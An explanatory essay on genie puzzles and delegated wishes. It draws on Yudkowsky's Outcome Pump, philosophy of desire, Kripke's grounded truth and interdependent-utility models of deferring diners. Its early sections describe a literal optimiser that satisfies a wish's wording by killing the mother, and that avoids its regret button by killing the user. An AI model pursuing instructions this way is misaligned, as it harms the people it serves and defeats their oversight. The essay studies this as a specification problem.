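# Wishing with another's values: genie puzzles and the circularity of delegated wishes

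## Genies, wishes and indirect instructions

A genie puzzle is a thought experiment about the wording of wishes. A wisher may ask one thing of a genie, a powerful agent or mechanism that then brings it about. In the folk tales, the wish goes wrong because the wisher asks for the wrong thing or describes the right thing carelessly. A person who is afraid of wishing badly can instead ask the genie to grant whatever they *should* wish for, or whatever a wiser friend would wish for in their place. This wish describes how to find an outcome and leaves the genie to find it. Philosophers of desire, logicians who study self-reference and writers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) have all taken an interest in such instructions, partly because surprisingly many of them fail to specify any outcome.

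Indirect requests of this kind go back at least to Socrates, who, according to Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, asked the gods simply for good gifts because he thought they knew best which things are good. He thought praying for gold or power was like praying for a gamble or a fight, since nobody can tell how it will turn out. *Alcibiades II*, a short dialogue traditionally attributed to Plato but considered spurious by its translator, contains a poet's more cautious prayer, which asks Zeus to send what is good whether or not people pray for it, and to keep away what is bad even when they beg for it. Both prayers assume a listener who knows what is good and is willing to give it. Genies do not have that reputation, so a wisher might reasonably prefer to describe the outcome carefully.

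### Why describing the outcome fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that no amount of care is enough. The genie in his example is the Outcome Pump, a gadget rather than an AI, with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, it lands heads, because every future with tails resets. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. With a 99% chance for heads and 1% for tails, the odds on a fair coin become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome with initial probability *p* and reset probability *r* has a share of the surviving futures proportional to *p* × (1 − *r*).

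The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The Pump does not accept instructions in English, but it has scanners, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air and far from the centre.

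An example with invented numbers shows why this is not a malfunction. Suppose a firefighter had one chance in a hundred of carrying the mother thirty metres, and an explosion that would throw her three hundred metres had one chance in a million. Suppose the user's settings let the thirty-metre future survive one time in a billion and the three-hundred-metre future one time in a thousand. Multiplying these gives 10⁻¹¹ for the firefighter and 10⁻⁹ for the explosion, so the explosion is now a hundred times more likely, and the calculation takes no account of whether the mother is alive.

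The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button as a safeguard. Every setting carries an enormous penalty for futures in which the user presses it, which should steer the Pump away from outcomes the user would regret. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. This outcome avoids the penalty, which applies only if the user presses the button.

The natural response is to add an exception. But if the user forbids outcomes that scatter the building over too large a volume, the mother could fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. If they forbid that too, a rescue worker could carry out her body once the fire has burned down. Yudkowsky thinks the list has no natural end, because the user finds each exception by imagining an outcome and judging it. They object to the explosion because they imagine it and see that she would die, not because they already had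 a rule against blowing up buildings with relatives in them. A complete list would have to include the user's judgement on every course that events could take.

Those judgements draw on many preferences. The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not terrified by the rescue. The user would rather she ended up on a desert island than dead, but would prefer to have her home. The user would accept the family dog dying to fetch help, but would prefer that it survived. Nobody knows beforehand which of these preferences will matter in the emergency. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description would cover them all, but he expects it to be long, and concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note of May 2024 he insisted that this length, the algorithmic complexity of human values, had been his point all along. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing at the same institute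 as Yudkowsky, reached a similar conclusion about programming a machine to want what people want, and drew on moral psychology and neuroeconomics as well as thought experiments. Their work gives the claim some support beyond the parable, though that support still comes from people who already believed it.

Some readers thought the parable proves less than it seems to. One of them, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, proposed interviewing the genie. The wisher would ask how it intends to carry out the wish, object when it mentions the gas main, and let it proceed only when the plan sounds right. A genie that is clueless but not malicious has no reason to hide anything, so this would work against the explosion, at least with a genie that can talk. Another reader replied that people have almost no intuition for chains of very improbable events, and that the harm in a plan may be delayed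 or hard to see. The interview also relies on the wisher's own judgement of each plan, so it is only as good as that judgement and doesn't help someone who distrusted their own wishes to begin with.

### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky describes three kinds of genies. With the first kind, such as the Outcome Pump, no wish is safe. The second kind is too weak or too stupid for safety to matter much. To the third kind, one can safely say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." A genie belongs to this last kind only if it shares all of the wisher's standards of judgement, in which case the wisher may not need to tell it anything.

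The sorting is rough. One reader pointed out that it omits nearly safe genies, such as one that adopts the moral code of a random living human before acting, and guessed that these far outnumber the perfectly safe ones. Another doubted whether shared standards guarantee safety, arguing that people judge well partly because they have only ever chosen from a narrow range of options. Tastiness was a decent guide to healthy food until manufacturers could search through thousands of recipes for the tastiest. A genie searches a far wider range, where the wisher's standards, even faithfully applied, might select things whose only merit is that they score well. The same reader admitted that the worry makes sense only if something can be valuable without being valuable by human standards, which is not obvious.

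The sentence itself has a more immediate difficulty, because it assumes there is already an answer to what the wisher should wish for. A commenter on the essay proposed a similar wish, asking the genie to interpret wishes the way the wisher does. Another objected that much of anyone's interpretation does not exist until somebody asks, and that the answers may vary with the order of the questions. A third thought this mostly harmless. If the wish is for long life, and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance, the wisher may have no settled preference, but for the same reason will hardly mind which one they get. They would certainly object strongly to being turned into a fungal colony. This is a good reply where the gaps are small, but it does not help if the whole answer is missing.

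### What Fred asked for and what he wanted

Asking for what one *should* wish for makes sense only if that can differ from what one does ask for. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who only hands over box A has not helped him.

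Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what has gone wrong. Opening box A disappointed Fred, and box B would have made him happier. He will look back and wish that he had chosen differently. What he wanted was "the box containing the diamond", and he said "box A" only because of a guess. Had he known the facts, he would have asked for box B. All of these point to the same box, and that is why the case is easy. They are not equivalent, though. The first two concern how Fred feels afterwards, which a genie could arrange by other means, for instance by making him delighted with an empty box. The others concern what he was after when he spoke. Yudkowsky calls what Fred picks his decision and what he wants in the fuller sense his volition, and advises anyone who finds a genie bottle to lock it away unless the genie attends to the second. (His proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, applies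 the idea to humanity as a whole.)

In ordinary English, we can say that someone wants something without knowing that she wants it. In *Paradoxical Desires*, Jerzak (2018) gives the example of a woman on her way to Harlem who knows nothing about the New York subway. A bystander can say that she wants to take the A train, because he is using his own knowledge of the trains to work out what would serve her. Jerzak calls this kind of report advisory, in contrast to the more familiar kind, which predicts what a person will do. He also describes John, who wants to drink the beer in front of him, not knowing that his enemies have poisoned it. John drinks it and dies. Jerzak sees some appeal both in saying that John got what he wanted and in saying that he didn't, but thinks that John's *strongest* desire must have been for a beer without poison in it. That looks right. As in the burning building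 example, the short request stood for a longer one that John would not have thought to state.

People can also choose something they don't really want without making a mistake. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a behavioural sense, which is being disposed for whatever reason to try to get it, from wanting it in a fuller sense that involves genuine attraction. A man who drags himself to a reunion wants to go only in the behavioural sense. A genie that inferred his wishes from his behaviour alone would keep sending him to reunions.

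### Values, deference and where it stops

Fred's ignorance can be removed without changing anything else in the case. His *values* are whatever ranks outcomes for him, as distinct from what he knows and what he can do. They rank the diamond above an empty box with or without that ignorance. Similarly, a woman who prefers fish to meat still prefers it when she doesn't know that the restaurant serves fish, or when she can't afford it.

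A *direct wish* describes the outcome wanted, such as "I want a red bicycle." The instruction to get the mother out of the building is a direct wish, even with fifty exceptions added. A *delegated wish* specifies an outcome by referring to somebody's actual or hypothetical wishes. Jerzak's example is a parent who wants to give a daughter whatever she most wants for her birthday, without knowing what that is. If she wants a red bicycle, this parent will try to buy the same present as a parent who had simply decided on a red bicycle. But if she changes her mind the day before and wants a drum kit, the first parent will look for a drum kit instead. Fred could also have used a delegated wish, by asking for the box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. That wish picks out exactly one box, B, so a genie could act on it.

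The daughter may herself defer to someone. Perhaps she wants whatever her best friend is getting, and the friend wants a skateboard. The parent's wish then runs through two people, but it still reaches an object because the friend's preference is about skateboards, not about what anyone else wants. A preference about outcomes that doesn't defer to anyone's wishes is a *ground*. Yudkowsky sets a similar requirement for procedures when he writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", meaning that somebody has to supply a definition of wanting that already works tolerably well before a machine can ask what people want.

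Some chains of delegated wishes have no ground because they return to their own start. Such a chain is a *loop*. For example, a diner wants to eat wherever his companions most want to eat, and they want to eat wherever he does. Jerzak reports that he and his colleagues are often stuck in this state. He advises against such desires unless they come with some more basic desire, such as someone at the table wanting noodles.

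A *fixed point* is an answer that stays the same when it is put back into the instruction that produced it. Suppose a host tells a guest to take the seat she would want once she was sitting in it. She tries the chair by the fire, finds it too hot, and moves to the one by the window, where she wants to stay. The window seat, unlike the chair by the fire, is a fixed point of the host's instruction. An instruction can also have several fixed points or none. If the guest were easy-going and would be content in any chair once in it, every chair would be a fixed point. Yudkowsky imagines a person who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Yudkowsky calls this muddle, and an instruction to do whatever that person will turn out to have wanted has no fixed point. He also allows that different reasonable definitions of what people want, each left to revise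 itself, might settle at different self-consistent end points or at the same one.

"Whatever she most wants" and "wherever they most want to eat" have the same grammar, and the speaker may be equally sincere in both cases. The first wish leads to a bicycle, but the second can leave a hungry group with no restaurant chosen. A wisher who turns to the genie because they do not trust their own wishes cannot tell from the words alone which kind of wish they have made. This raises the question of when a delegated wish picks out an outcome and when it only seems to.

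## Wishing with someone else's values

A wisher who doubts their own wishes can ask the genie to grant "what X would wish for with Y's values", where X and Y are the wisher and the genie, in either order. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on the burning building proposed several similar wishes. One reader, apparently Nick Tarleton, wished for a genie that shares all of his criteria of judgement. Another wanted a genie with the wisher's goals and prior probabilities, which are the wisher's degrees of belief before seeing any evidence. A third thought that the genie need not share anybody's values, as long as it works out what the wisher would give themselves if they had its powers. All three proposals rely on the wisher's values, but they differ over whether to keep the wisher's beliefs and limitations as well.

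### What the phrase leaves open

"What X would wish for with Y's values" describes a hypothetical wisher, and we need to know four things to work out what this person would ask for. Their values rank the outcomes. Their knowledge determines which outcome they expect from each wish. Their situation, including their body, surroundings and powers, affects how much good an outcome would do them. The list of permitted wishes limits what they can ask for.

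The phrase specifies only whose values to use. It suggests that X supplies the knowledge and the situation, but a legalistic genie could read it differently. If either the wisher or the genie can supply each of the values, the knowledge and the situation, there are eight possible hypothetical wishers (2 × 2 × 2), even before we decide what they may ask for. One of the eight takes all three from the genie, so asking what that wisher would want amounts to asking what the genie wants. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, the philosopher and economist Broome (1993) similarly argues that if I imagined myself in another person's life and took on every aspect of their personality, nothing of my own would be left.

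An example with invented numbers shows how much each of the four matters. The wisher and the genie score the three permitted wishes as follows.

| | Garden | Gold | Broken lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisher's values | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Genie's values | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If the hypothetical wisher shares the actual wisher's values, and both know all the relevant facts, the answer is the garden. If only the hypothetical wisher's values change, the answer becomes the broken lamp.

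Now suppose the hypothetical wisher has the wisher's values again, but only the genie knows that the soil is too salty for anything to grow. The wisher would score a dead garden at 1. The hypothetical wisher asks for gold if they have the genie's knowledge, but if they have only the wisher's knowledge, they ask for the garden and get dead plants.

The hypothetical wisher's situation matters in the same way. Suppose the soil is good, but the hypothetical wisher lives in the genie's lamp, where plants get no light. They will ask for gold, even though the actual wisher has a sunny yard. If the list of permitted wishes also included a garden with gold under the roses, that would presumably beat everything in the table.

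### Borrowing the genie's values

The outcome of the wish "Grant what I would wish for with your values" depends only on the genie's scores. The wisher therefore gets a broken lamp, which they scored lowest on the list. The wish sounds humble and rather safe because the wisher is still the one doing the imaginary wishing.

On the natural reading, the wisher still contributes their own ignorance. Suppose there are two lamps, and the genie knows that the one on the shelf is broken and the one in the cellar works, but the wisher believes the reverse. The hypothetical wisher, who now loves broken lamps, will ask for the one in the cellar and receive a working lamp, which neither party wanted.

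Someone might still choose this wish because they think the genie's values are better than theirs, as Socrates thought the gods were better judges of what is good. If the genie really is a better judge, the broken lamp is the right thing to have, however odd it seems. But the wording of the wish doesn't make the genie a better judge. A wisher with independent reasons for trusting the genie's values could tell it to do as it likes, and would then benefit from its knowledge as well.

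### Lending the genie one's own values

The wish "Grant what you would wish for with my values" gets the wisher the garden, or the gold if the genie knows about the salt. This is what the wisher already wants, adjusted for facts that the genie knows and the wisher doesn't. Fred would have got his diamond with this wish.

A Physics Forums member reached nearly the same conclusion by different reasoning in the thread *If you had one wish, what would it be?* The member proposed that the genie grant a wish only in a way that the wisher would approve if they could preview it. Someone asked what would make the genie stick to the preview, and the member explained that no preview takes place. The approval is a condition on the outcome, and it combines the wisher's own values with knowledge they lack.

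The gain depends on using the genie's knowledge. One reader wanted a genie with the wisher's prior probabilities, but someone objected that an omnipotent genie as ignorant as the wisher is hardly the best one available. Another reader added that there is no need to wish for such a genie, because a person giving orders to an unsafe genie already forms with it a very powerful system that has that person's beliefs.

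None of this helps with doubts about values. Suppose the wisher suspects they want the garden only to spite a neighbour. If the neighbour moved away last week, the genie's knowledge is useful, because the garden no longer spites anybody. But suppose the neighbour is still there, and the wisher knows all the facts but doubts whether spite should count for so much. The genie borrows the spite along with the wisher's other values, so it scores the garden at 10 and recommends it. A wisher in this position might do better to ask about a wiser version of themselves, but that is a different wish with its own problems.

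A wisher's values can also change over time. In the discussion of what a wisher would give themselves with a genie's powers, one reader objected that people don't always give themselves safe things. Someone replied that a person who cares about safety will include it in what they ask for, provided that their preferences are stable and consistent, but conceded that they often aren't. An alcoholic may throw away a bottle of wine this morning so that he can't drink it tonight. If he asks a genie to act on "my values", he could mean his values this morning, in which case the genie will remove the bottle, or his values tonight, in which case it will refill it.

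The reader who said that the genie need not share the wisher's values compared it to a traveller who follows a foreign country's customs without holding its values. That seems possible, but for the wish to work, the borrowed values must settle the whole outcome. If the imagined genie says only "a garden", the actual genie, who still prefers broken lamps, has to fill in the details when granting the wish, and all the problems with short descriptions return.

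### When the hypothetical wisher delegates too

So far the hypothetical wisher could ask only for a garden, gold or a lamp. The actual wisher could also make a delegated wish, and did. If the hypothetical wisher can too, they may say exactly the same sentence.

Suppose a wisher tells a genie, "Grant what I would wish for with your values." The genie imagines the wisher with its own values. This imagined person knows no more than the wisher and may be just as cautious, and if so makes the same wish. The genie must then imagine this person with its values, but they already have them, so it imagines the same person again. If *S*(*p*) is person *p* after receiving the genie's values, then *S*(*S*(*p*)) = *S*(*p*). The chain is therefore a loop with one member rather than an endless series of new wishers.

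"Grant what you would wish for with my values" asks what the genie would wish for if it had the wisher's values. If this hypothetical genie makes the same wish, the loop depends on whom "you" refers to. If "you" still refers to the genie, the hypothetical genie has to answer the same question again. If "you" refers to the wisher, the question becomes what the wisher would wish for with their own values. But the wisher has already asked the genie to decide, so the two defer to each other.

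Suppose the hypothetical wisher's answer is "whatever my answer is". This gives the genie too many answers to act on. If the answer is the garden, the instruction returns the garden, so the garden is a fixed point, and so are the gold and the broken lamp. A genie that may pick any of these will pick the broken lamp, and the wisher cannot complain that the genie disobeyed.

The hypothetical wisher doesn't have to repeat the sentence, though. Someone who knows everything relevant and scores the garden at 10 gains nothing by delegating, since a delegated wish could bring them nothing better. A rule that breaks ties in favour of naming an outcome would be enough to stop this person from delegating. The risk of repetition is greater when the hypothetical wisher inherits the doubt that made the actual wisher delegate. The phrase also leaves open whether this doubt comes with the values, the knowledge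 or neither.

The obvious repair is to forbid delegated wishes by the hypothetical wisher. The hypothetical wisher must then choose the garden, the gold or the lamp, and there is exactly one answer if no options tie for their top score. The ban must apply only to the hypothetical wisher, because a ban on everyone would also forbid the actual wisher's own wish.

Banning delegated wishes has a drawback, however, because many of them are harmless and useful. The parent choosing a birthday present would have to name a red bicycle, and could not adjust if the daughter changed her mind. The ban also stops a hypothetical wisher who knows too little from relying on someone who knows more. In the story of the two lamps, the imagined wisher could have avoided the mistake by saying, "Grant what you would wish for." That wish leads to the lamp on the shelf, because the genie's preference about lamps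 is a ground.

It is also hard to specify which wishes to ban. In a short story by Ted Prodromou in the magazine Strange Horizons, a genie complains about meta-wishes, or wishes about wishes. The wisher offers to use a wish to cancel all future meta-wishes. In return, the wisher wants to know about every other usable wish on the planet, from lamps on beaches to magic carp. The genie estimates that this information could yield fourteen more wishes, or as many as seventeen with luck. A ban broad enough to cover such a request might also rule out a wish for one's children to be happy, since their happiness depends partly on getting what they want.

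A narrower rule would allow a delegated wish whenever its chain reaches a ground. This would allow the parent's wish and exclude the loops. But the genie would have to follow each chain to its end to know whether the rule permits the wish, and the wisher generally can't do this.

### Values about oneself

Genies in stories often want to be free. Suppose the wisher is in prison, the genie cannot leave its lamp, and each wants to get out and doesn't care about the other. The permitted wishes are to open the cell and to open the lamp. The prisoner says, "Grant what I would wish for with your values." Would a prisoner with the genie's values want to free the genie or themselves?

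Philosophers distinguish these two ways of caring about oneself, often through examples about belief. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, recall one from the philosopher John Perry. In a supermarket, he knows that someone is spilling sugar, but not that it is him. He straightens the sack in his cart only when he thinks, "I am making a mess." The thought that John Perry is making a mess would not have been enough if he had forgotten who he was. Preferences can also be *self-locating*. A wish that I be free differs from a wish that a particular named person be free, even when I am that person.

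Greaves and Lederman represent the difference with *centred worlds*. A centred world is a pair (*x*, *i*) of a possible world *x* and an individual *i* in it, the "centre", to whom "I" refers. Let *c* be the world in which the cell opens and *l* the world in which the lamp opens. The genie prefers (*l*, genie) to (*c*, genie). If it values the genie's freedom, no matter who is at the centre, then a prisoner with its values prefers (*l*, prisoner) to (*c*, prisoner). If it values the freedom of whoever is at the centre, the prisoner prefers (*c*, prisoner) to (*l*, prisoner).

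| | Values about a named individual | Self-locating values |
|---|---|---|
| "What I would wish for with your values" | The lamp opens | The cell opens |
| "What you would wish for with my values" | The cell opens | The lamp opens |

The genie's past behaviour won't reveal which kind of value it has, because it has only ever chosen as itself, and in that position both kinds always lead to the same choices. It isn't automatically safe for the prisoner to lend the genie their own values either. If the prisoner's value is "I should be free", a genie with that value will want to leave the lamp.

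The garden example has the same gap. The wisher's 10 might be the value of the wisher's having a garden or of having a garden oneself, and a genie that borrowed the self-locating value would want a garden of its own. Greaves and Lederman point out that ordinary preferences hold the centre fixed. When we say that someone prefers meat to fish, we usually mean that she prefers being herself and eating meat to being herself and eating fish. The wisher can close the gap by building this into the wording and asking for whatever the genie, using the wisher's values, would want *for the wisher*. This settles who gets the garden, but not whether the wisher was right to want one.

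### Is there a ranking that everyone shares?

A wisher with doubts of this deeper kind might hope for a ranking that covers values as well as outcomes. It would compare being someone who loves gardens and has a garden with being someone who loves broken lamps and has a broken lamp. The wisher could then ask for the best combination without having to choose whose values to start from.

Economists have studied rankings like this for a different purpose, to compare how well off different people are. In the tradition that goes back to John Harsanyi, they are called *extended preferences*. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each of them can also rank four further alternatives: eating meat or fish as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat or fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Makena knows that she will never be Laurence, but this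 doesn't make her ranking meaningless, since a sick person can also prefer to be well without any prospect of recovery.

Harsanyi thought that everyone has the same extended preferences. His argument, as reconstructed by Broome and by Greaves and Lederman, is that people's tastes differ because of their genes and histories, according to psychological laws that are the same for everybody. If the description of each life includes these causes, nothing remains to make people disagree about which life is preferable. The wisher and the genie would then rank lives the same way.

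Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on their age *t*, and the function

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

represents them. When there is more comfort than excitement, *U* rises with age. This doesn't mean that the person likes getting older. Multiplying *U* by 100/*t* gives log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*, which represents the same preferences at every age, but falls as *t* rises whenever *e* is greater than 1. The function ranks amounts of comfort and excitement for a person of a given age and contains no information about which age is better.

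Comparing the scores for the garden and the lamp would be the same mistake. The scores compare outcomes only within a row, so the wisher can't use them to choose which row to adopt. The gardener with a garden and the lamp-lover with a broken lamp both score 10, but that doesn't mean their lives are equally good. If we double all the genie's scores, to 2, 4 and 20, they represent the same preferences and lead to the same choices, but the lamp-lover now seems better off. If we halve the original scores instead, the gardener seems better off.

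Thinking about the causes of one's values does not free one from them either. Broome prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's because he values knowledge. He realises that as a financial adviser he would not value it as he does, but he compares the lives using the values he has now: "Since those are my values, I cannot escape them". The adviser, comparing the same two lives, would choose her own. Broome doubts that either of them is irrational or lacks information. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better, though he is sure that some lives are better than others. *Extended preferences* (Broome, 1998) later treated the failure of Harsanyi's approach as a reason to reject the view that we can learn about people's well-being only from their preferences.

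Broome's reply seems decisive against the argument from causes, but it also has an awkward consequence for anyone tempted to borrow a genie's values. Greaves and Lederman develop the reply using the example of Olga, an academic, and Neil, a banker. Olga may think so little of a banker's preferences that she now wants them to go unsatisfied if she ever comes to have them. Similarly, a wisher may correctly predict that with the genie's values they would wish for a broken lamp, and hope now that nobody grants that wish.

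Harsanyi wanted to rule such attitudes out. He held that everyone must accept each person's own ranking of outcomes for that person, and compared this to letting consumers decide for themselves what to buy. But respecting someone's choice doesn't require sharing the preference behind it. Quinn can happily let Petra order meat and still prefer to eat fish if he were Petra with Petra's tastes.

One could restore agreement by requiring that a fully informed and rational person prefer one life to another exactly when it is the better life. All such people would then agree, and at least one of Olga and Neil would be irrational. But on the theory in question, a life is better *because* fully informed and rational people prefer it. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as one whose beliefs about mathematics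 are true. They object that nothing independent settles which life is better or which preferences are rational. They see no problem with preferences about lives that already include preferences, just as there is nothing wrong with beliefs about a world that includes people's beliefs. They accept that the position is consistent, but find it highly unattractive. A wisher who asked for whatever fully rational people would prefer would learn only that they prefer the better outcome, which is better because they prefer it.

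## When each party defers to the other

Two people can get into a similar circle by being polite. Suppose there are only two of Jerzak's diners, and each describes the restaurant they want as the one the other wants. Both descriptions are accurate if both want Thai food, if both want pizza, or even if both want a restaurant that closed ten years ago. In a town with forty restaurants, there are forty fixed points. The descriptions rule out only the cases in which the two want different places. With spite on one side, as in Jerzak's case of Mal and Ben, there may be no fixed point at all. These two diners wish each other well and nothing they want is contradictory, but their descriptions don't determine where they should eat.

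The gap remains even after they have eaten. Suppose they end up in a Thai restaurant because it is raining. The first diner got what she most wanted if the second diner wanted Thai, and he wanted Thai if she did. We could say that both wanted Thai all along, or that both wanted pizza, and no further fact about either of them favours one story over the other.

### Sentences without a ground

The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same structure. It is true if we call it true and false if we call it false. Neither verdict leads to a contradiction, but we have nothing to check that would decide between them.

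The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), described a way to separate such sentences from ordinary ones. Someone learning the word "true" starts without having classed any sentence as true or false. They can judge "Snow is white" by looking at snow, then judge "'Snow is white' is true", and then a sentence about that sentence. Each round adds more sentences until, after infinitely many rounds, another round would add nothing. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a truth value by then. "This sentence is true" never gets one, because the learner would have to judge it before judging it. They could give it a truth value only by choosing one, and either choice would let them use the word "true" consistently.

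We can sort delegated wishes in the same way. In the birthday present example, we can list the friend's wish for a skateboard in the first round, the daughter's wish for one in the second, and her parent's wish to buy one in the third. We can never list the two diners' wishes, however many rounds we allow.

Kripke stressed that whether a sentence is grounded can depend on ordinary facts as well as on its wording. The same is true of wishes that defer to other people's wishes. Suppose five people are choosing a restaurant, and some of them want to go wherever most of the five want to go. If three people simply want noodles, they are already a majority, so the other two want noodles as well. But if only two simply want noodles, the three who defer to the majority could all want noodles, or they could all want pizza. If they all want pizza, they are themselves the majority, so they want what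 the majority wants. Pizza is therefore a fixed point, even though nobody wants it independently of what the others want.

### Deferring by degrees

Most people who defer to a friend defer only partly. They have some taste of their own and also care whether the friend is happy. Economists represent this with *interdependent utilities*. A utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies someone, and utilities are interdependent when one person's number depends on another's.

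For each restaurant, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be how much the two diners would enjoy the food, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be how satisfied they would be overall. Let *a* be the weight that each puts on the other's satisfaction. Then

*u*₁ = *v*₁ + *a*·*u*₂

*u*₂ = *v*₂ + *a*·*u*₁

This looks as circular as before, since we need *u*₂ to find *u*₁ and *u*₁ to find *u*₂. But if we put the second equation into the first, we get *u*₁ = *v*₁ + *a*·*v*₂ + *a*²·*u*₁, and therefore

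*u*₁ = (*v*₁ + *a*·*v*₂)/(1 − *a*²)

with *u*₂ = (*v*₂ + *a*·*v*₁)/(1 − *a*²) by the same steps. When *a* is between 0 and 1, each restaurant has exactly one pair of satisfaction scores. The circle is harmless because every trip around it counts for less than the last. The first diner enjoys her food, then enjoys the second diner's enjoyment at a discount, then enjoys his enjoyment of hers at a larger discount, and the total approaches a limit.

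Suppose the first diner's enjoyment would be 4 for Thai food and 0 for pizza, and the second's would be 2 for Thai food and 5 for pizza. Their overall scores depend on *a* as follows.

| Weight *a* | First diner: Thai | First diner: pizza | Second diner: Thai | Second diner: pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.9 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 26.3 |

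At *a* = 0.5 they still disagree, but at *a* = 0.9 both prefer Thai. The second diner switches at *a* = 0.75, where the tops of the fractions, 2 + 4*a* for Thai and 5 for pizza, are equal. For the first diner, the tops are 4 + 2*a* for Thai and 5*a* for pizza, so she would switch only if *a* were above 4/3, which is outside the range.

The second diner gives way because Thai has the larger total enjoyment, 6 against 5. As *a* approaches 1, each diner's ranking approaches a ranking by this total. If he enjoyed pizza at 7 instead of 5, the totals would be 6 and 7, and the first diner would give way once *a* passed 0.8. So people who defer to each other a great deal can agree on a choice that reflects both of their tastes. They can agree even if only one of them has a taste. If the second diner doesn't care at all about food, he will want Thai only because she enjoys it.

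At *a* = 1 this no longer works. Substituting one equation into the other gives *u*₁ = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *u*₁, which can hold only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ add up to zero. For Thai food they add up to 6, so there is no solution. Each diner's satisfaction increases the other's by the full amount, and the total grows without limit. If neither diner has any tastes of their own, all the *v* are zero and the equations reduce to *u*₁ = *u*₂, which any two equal numbers solve. Both diners could score Thai food at 5 or at 1,000, and pizza at any other number.

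Jerzak's diners have the second of these failures, which so far has required them to have no tastes at all. A small change to the equations allows for diners who enjoy noodles and still defer completely. Each diner now gives a share *d* of the weight to the other's satisfaction and the remaining 1 − *d* to their own enjoyment, so that *u*₁ = (1 − *d*)·*v*₁ + *d*·*u*₂, and similarly for *u*₂. The solution is *u*₁ = (*v*₁ + *d*·*v*₂)/(1 + *d*), which ranks the restaurants as before but no longer grows without limit. At *d* = 0.99, the diners give their own tastes only one per cent of the weight, but this is still enough to settle the scores, at about 3 for Thai food and 2.5 for pizza. At *d* = 1, their own enjoyment drops out of the equations, and any equal scores satisfy them, however much the diners like the food.

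*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) asks when systems like this one give each person a single ranking of who gets what. It also works out which changes to the equations leave those rankings unchanged, as the change from *a* to *d* does for every value below 1. An earlier puzzle, *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, puts Romeo and Juliet in the diners' position. They love spaghetti and each other, and each wears a hedonimeter on the abdomen under flimsy clothing, presumably so that the other can read it.

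Bergstrom's answer relies on the theory of *dominant-diagonal matrices*. In the simplest version, each person has a row containing a 1 for their own utility and the weights they put on everybody else's. The system behaves well if the other weights in each row add up to less than 1. For two diners, this means *a* must be below 1. For three diners who each care equally about the other two, it must be below 0.5, and for six diners it must be below 0.2. A weight that works for two diners can therefore leave a larger party without any consistent set of scores.

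The weights don't have to be equal. If the first diner's weight is *a* and the second's is *b*, the bottom of the fraction becomes 1 − *ab*, so one of them can have a weight of 1 as long as the other's is lower. The product *ab* is also more meaningful than either weight alone. Utilities have no natural unit, so we could double all of the second diner's numbers without changing what he prefers, as with the genie's scores for the garden and the lamp. We would then have to halve *a* and double *b* to describe the same two people, but *ab* would stay the same. The weight *a* describes how much the first diner cares about one unit of the second diner's enjoyment, not how much she should.

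Deference can also go on forever without returning to its start. Suppose each generation wants whatever the next generation will want. The chain then never reaches anyone who wants something independently. Some proposals for AI systems involve passing questions along in much this way. Bergstrom extends his theory to infinitely many people and uses it to study benevolence between generations. If each generation enjoys its own life at 1 and gives half weight to its successor's satisfaction, the first generation's total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2. With full weight, the total is infinite. As at the restaurant, the chain causes no trouble if each generation passes on a little less than it receives and at least one enjoys something itself.

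### People who say that they don't mind

Real diners who answer "anywhere is fine" usually aren't in Jerzak's loop, although they seem to be. Marketing researchers Peggy Liu and Kate Min studied this exchange in *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (2020). They distinguish the *requestor*, who asks for a preference, from the *responder*, who is supposed to give one.

They describe one of their experiments in The Conversation's *Decision-making experts explain how to avoid arguments over where to get dinner*. They approached pairs of people walking together on a university campus and picked one person from each pair at random to text the other a dinner invitation, offering a choice between two named restaurants. They also asked the senders whether they would rather their friend name a restaurant or say that either would be fine. The senders almost always wanted a name. Many of their friends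 replied that either was fine, even though the researchers found out separately that these friends had a preference. The same mismatch appeared in other experiments about films and museums.

So the responders had preferences but didn't state them. They hoped to seem agreeable, but in another of the experiments people preferred to spend time with friends who stated a clear choice. Korde and Langlois (2021), who interviewed Liu and Min for a piece also called *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?*, add that the requestor often asked in order to avoid deciding, and now has to decide after all. They also report that the mismatch occurs in groups as well as pairs, and that it shrinks when the requestor has a strong preference. This fits the equations, since someone who badly wants Thai food needs little information about other people's tastes and may be glad to hear that nobody has a competing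 preference.

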